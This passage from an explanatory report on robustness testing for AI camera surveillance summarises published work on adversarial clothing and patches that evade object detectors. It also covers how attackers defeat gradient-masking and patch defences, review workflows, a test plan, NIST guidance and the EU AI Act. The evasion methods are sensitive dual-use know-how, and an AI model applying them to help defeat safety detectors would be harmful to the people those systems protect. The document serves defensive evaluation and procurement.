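Researchers have already designed clothing to pass these checks, including AdvSerial's clothing for video and patterns for paired visible and infrared cameras. Each extra requirement makes an attack harder to design, but none of those experiments tested a system that flags disagreement as suspicious. Evidence that doesn't come from cameras, such as a door sensor's readings, is harder to influence with clothing.

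### Why a defence must face an attacker who knows it

A defence can look strong because it was tested with an unsuitable attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine new defences and found that seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless to an attacker. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

A defence that rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels can block attacks that rely on gradients without removing the adversarial examples. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the result after rounding, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to choose how to change the image. But an attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient, then check whether the finished image works with the rounding in place.

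Recent patch defences have similar problems. Zheng and colleagues found that attackers could easily get past SAC by designing the patch with it in mind. PAD held up much better, partly, they think, because it is hard to compute useful gradients through the large model it contains. The 2018 paper warned about this situation, so a better attack might still defeat PAD.

The clearest physical evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who designed a shirt and trousers to evade several defended versions of Faster R-CNN at once. They had the clothes made and filmed two people turning in circles while wearing them. The undefended detector missed the wearer in 96% of images. With each of nine defences, it still missed the wearer in more than 64%.

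Patch size explains part of this. One of the nine defences, FNC, helped considerably against a small patch. But when the researchers made the patch one and a half times as wide and designed it with FNC in mind, the detector did no better with FNC than without it. Tests that use only small patches can therefore give a buyer false confidence.

### Designing the human review

People can correct false alerts only if they have a real chance to. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) concludes that a person needs to verify every alert from a weapon detector, because no available system is always right. School systems in the state reported average starting costs of about $3,000 per school for AI video analysis, plus $100 to $300 per camera each year. Human monitoring usually costs extra.

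Requiring two people to confirm an alert lets fewer false alerts through, but it also misses more real threats. If two reviewers judge independently, and each wrongly confirms 5% of false alerts and recognises 90% of real threats, both will confirm 0.25% of the false alerts and 81% of the real threats. Rather than dismiss an alert they disagree on, the reviewers can send it to someone on site while they check another camera.

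Two reviewers who look at the same blurry still image aren't independent, and the second may simply trust the first. The second review is more independent if that person sees the original video or a view from another camera, but not the model's score or the first reviewer's verdict.

A cancellation should reach everyone who received the alert and change what they see when they open it. At Kenwood, the principal missed the cancellation and passed on a screenshot. A live link that shows "cancelled" across the picture would be safer than a screenshot, and dispatchers could check an alert's current status before sending officers. The software can also record who has opened the cancellation, so staff can phone anyone who hasn't.

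Operators can also limit what the system does before a person responds. Saving video or turning on a light does little harm if the alert is false, and staff can easily undo it, but calling armed police or unlocking a door can do serious harm within minutes. None of this helps when the system misses a real event, because reviewers receive no alert to check.

### A test plan for a complete system

A useful test measures the alerts that reach people, using the threshold and review process the site will use. If the supplier measures missed threats at a low threshold and false alerts at a high one, the results don't show how the system performs on both at any single threshold.

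| Test | Method | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operation | Run the system on the site's own cameras for several weeks | False alerts per camera-day, before and after human review |
| Missed events | Stage break-ins, falls or visible dummy weapons, after warning everyone nearby | Share of events with no alert within a set time |
| Hiding | Repeat the staged events in ordinary clothes, a random pattern and an optimised one | Missed events for each distance, camera and light level |
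| Faking | Show the cameras posters and harmless look-alike objects | False alerts per hour of trying |
| Altered video | Feed changed and replayed footage into a copy of the system | Share rejected, and any false alerts or missed events |

A camera-day is one camera running for one day. If 100 cameras run for 30 days and send 60 false alerts, the rate is 60 / 3,000 = 0.02 per camera-day. At that rate, a school district with 9,500 cameras would get 190 false alerts a day. Guo and colleagues list the increase in false detections and the share of objects that disappear as separate measures, rather than mixing them in a single accuracy score.

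A test also needs enough staged events, because a system that detects all of 20 events could still miss up to 14% in the long run. Testers need about 60 events without a miss to show that the true miss rate is probably below 5%. Tests of attacks also need enough trials, since a pattern that works in 18 of 20 photographs might work anywhere from 68% to 99% of the time. Neighbouring frames from one video look so alike that they hardly count as separate trials.

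Dela Cruz and colleagues ask researchers to report how an attack performs over time and across different sensors, distances and cameras. A buyer can ask for the same breakdown. An average over all distances could hide that a pattern works at five metres, where the entrance camera is, but fails at 20.

Testers should start with published attack patterns, then build attacks on public models and try them on the product. Finally, the supplier should give an independent team the model and full details of its defences, so that the team can design an attack specifically for that system. Most of the nine defences against adversarial clothing had not been tested this way. The site should repeat at least the main tests after every software update or change of camera, because either can invalidate earlier results.

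### What NIST and the EU AI Act ask for

NIST's 2025 taxonomy helps testers decide which attacks to include. It sorts them by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's aims, knowledge and access. The plan above mostly covers evasion, so a system that keeps learning after installation also needs a poisoning test, and one that answers outside queries needs a privacy test. NIST discusses adversarial training and certified methods as defences against evasion and warns that they reduce accuracy or require more computing power. The taxonomy doesn't set a pass mark or a maximum number of false alerts.

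Article 15 of the EU AI Act is legally binding but less specific about testing. High-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and suppliers must state the systems' accuracy figures in the instructions. Where appropriate, suppliers must also take measures against poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidential data. If a system keeps learning, they must limit the risk that its biased outputs distort its later training. A supplier could state an accuracy figure from a standard photo collection without reporting false alerts per camera-day, so a buyer should write that measure into the contract.

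Article 14 of the Act also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a high-risk remote face identification system before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control. Remote face identification counts as high-risk, but software that only confirms a claimed identity generally doesn't. A camera system that detects guns and doesn't identify anyone may fall outside the high-risk list, depending on where and how the operator uses it.

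The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as remote face identification. Buyers can check the current consolidated text for the date that applies. Until that date, a supplier's promise about robustness is binding only under the contract or another law.
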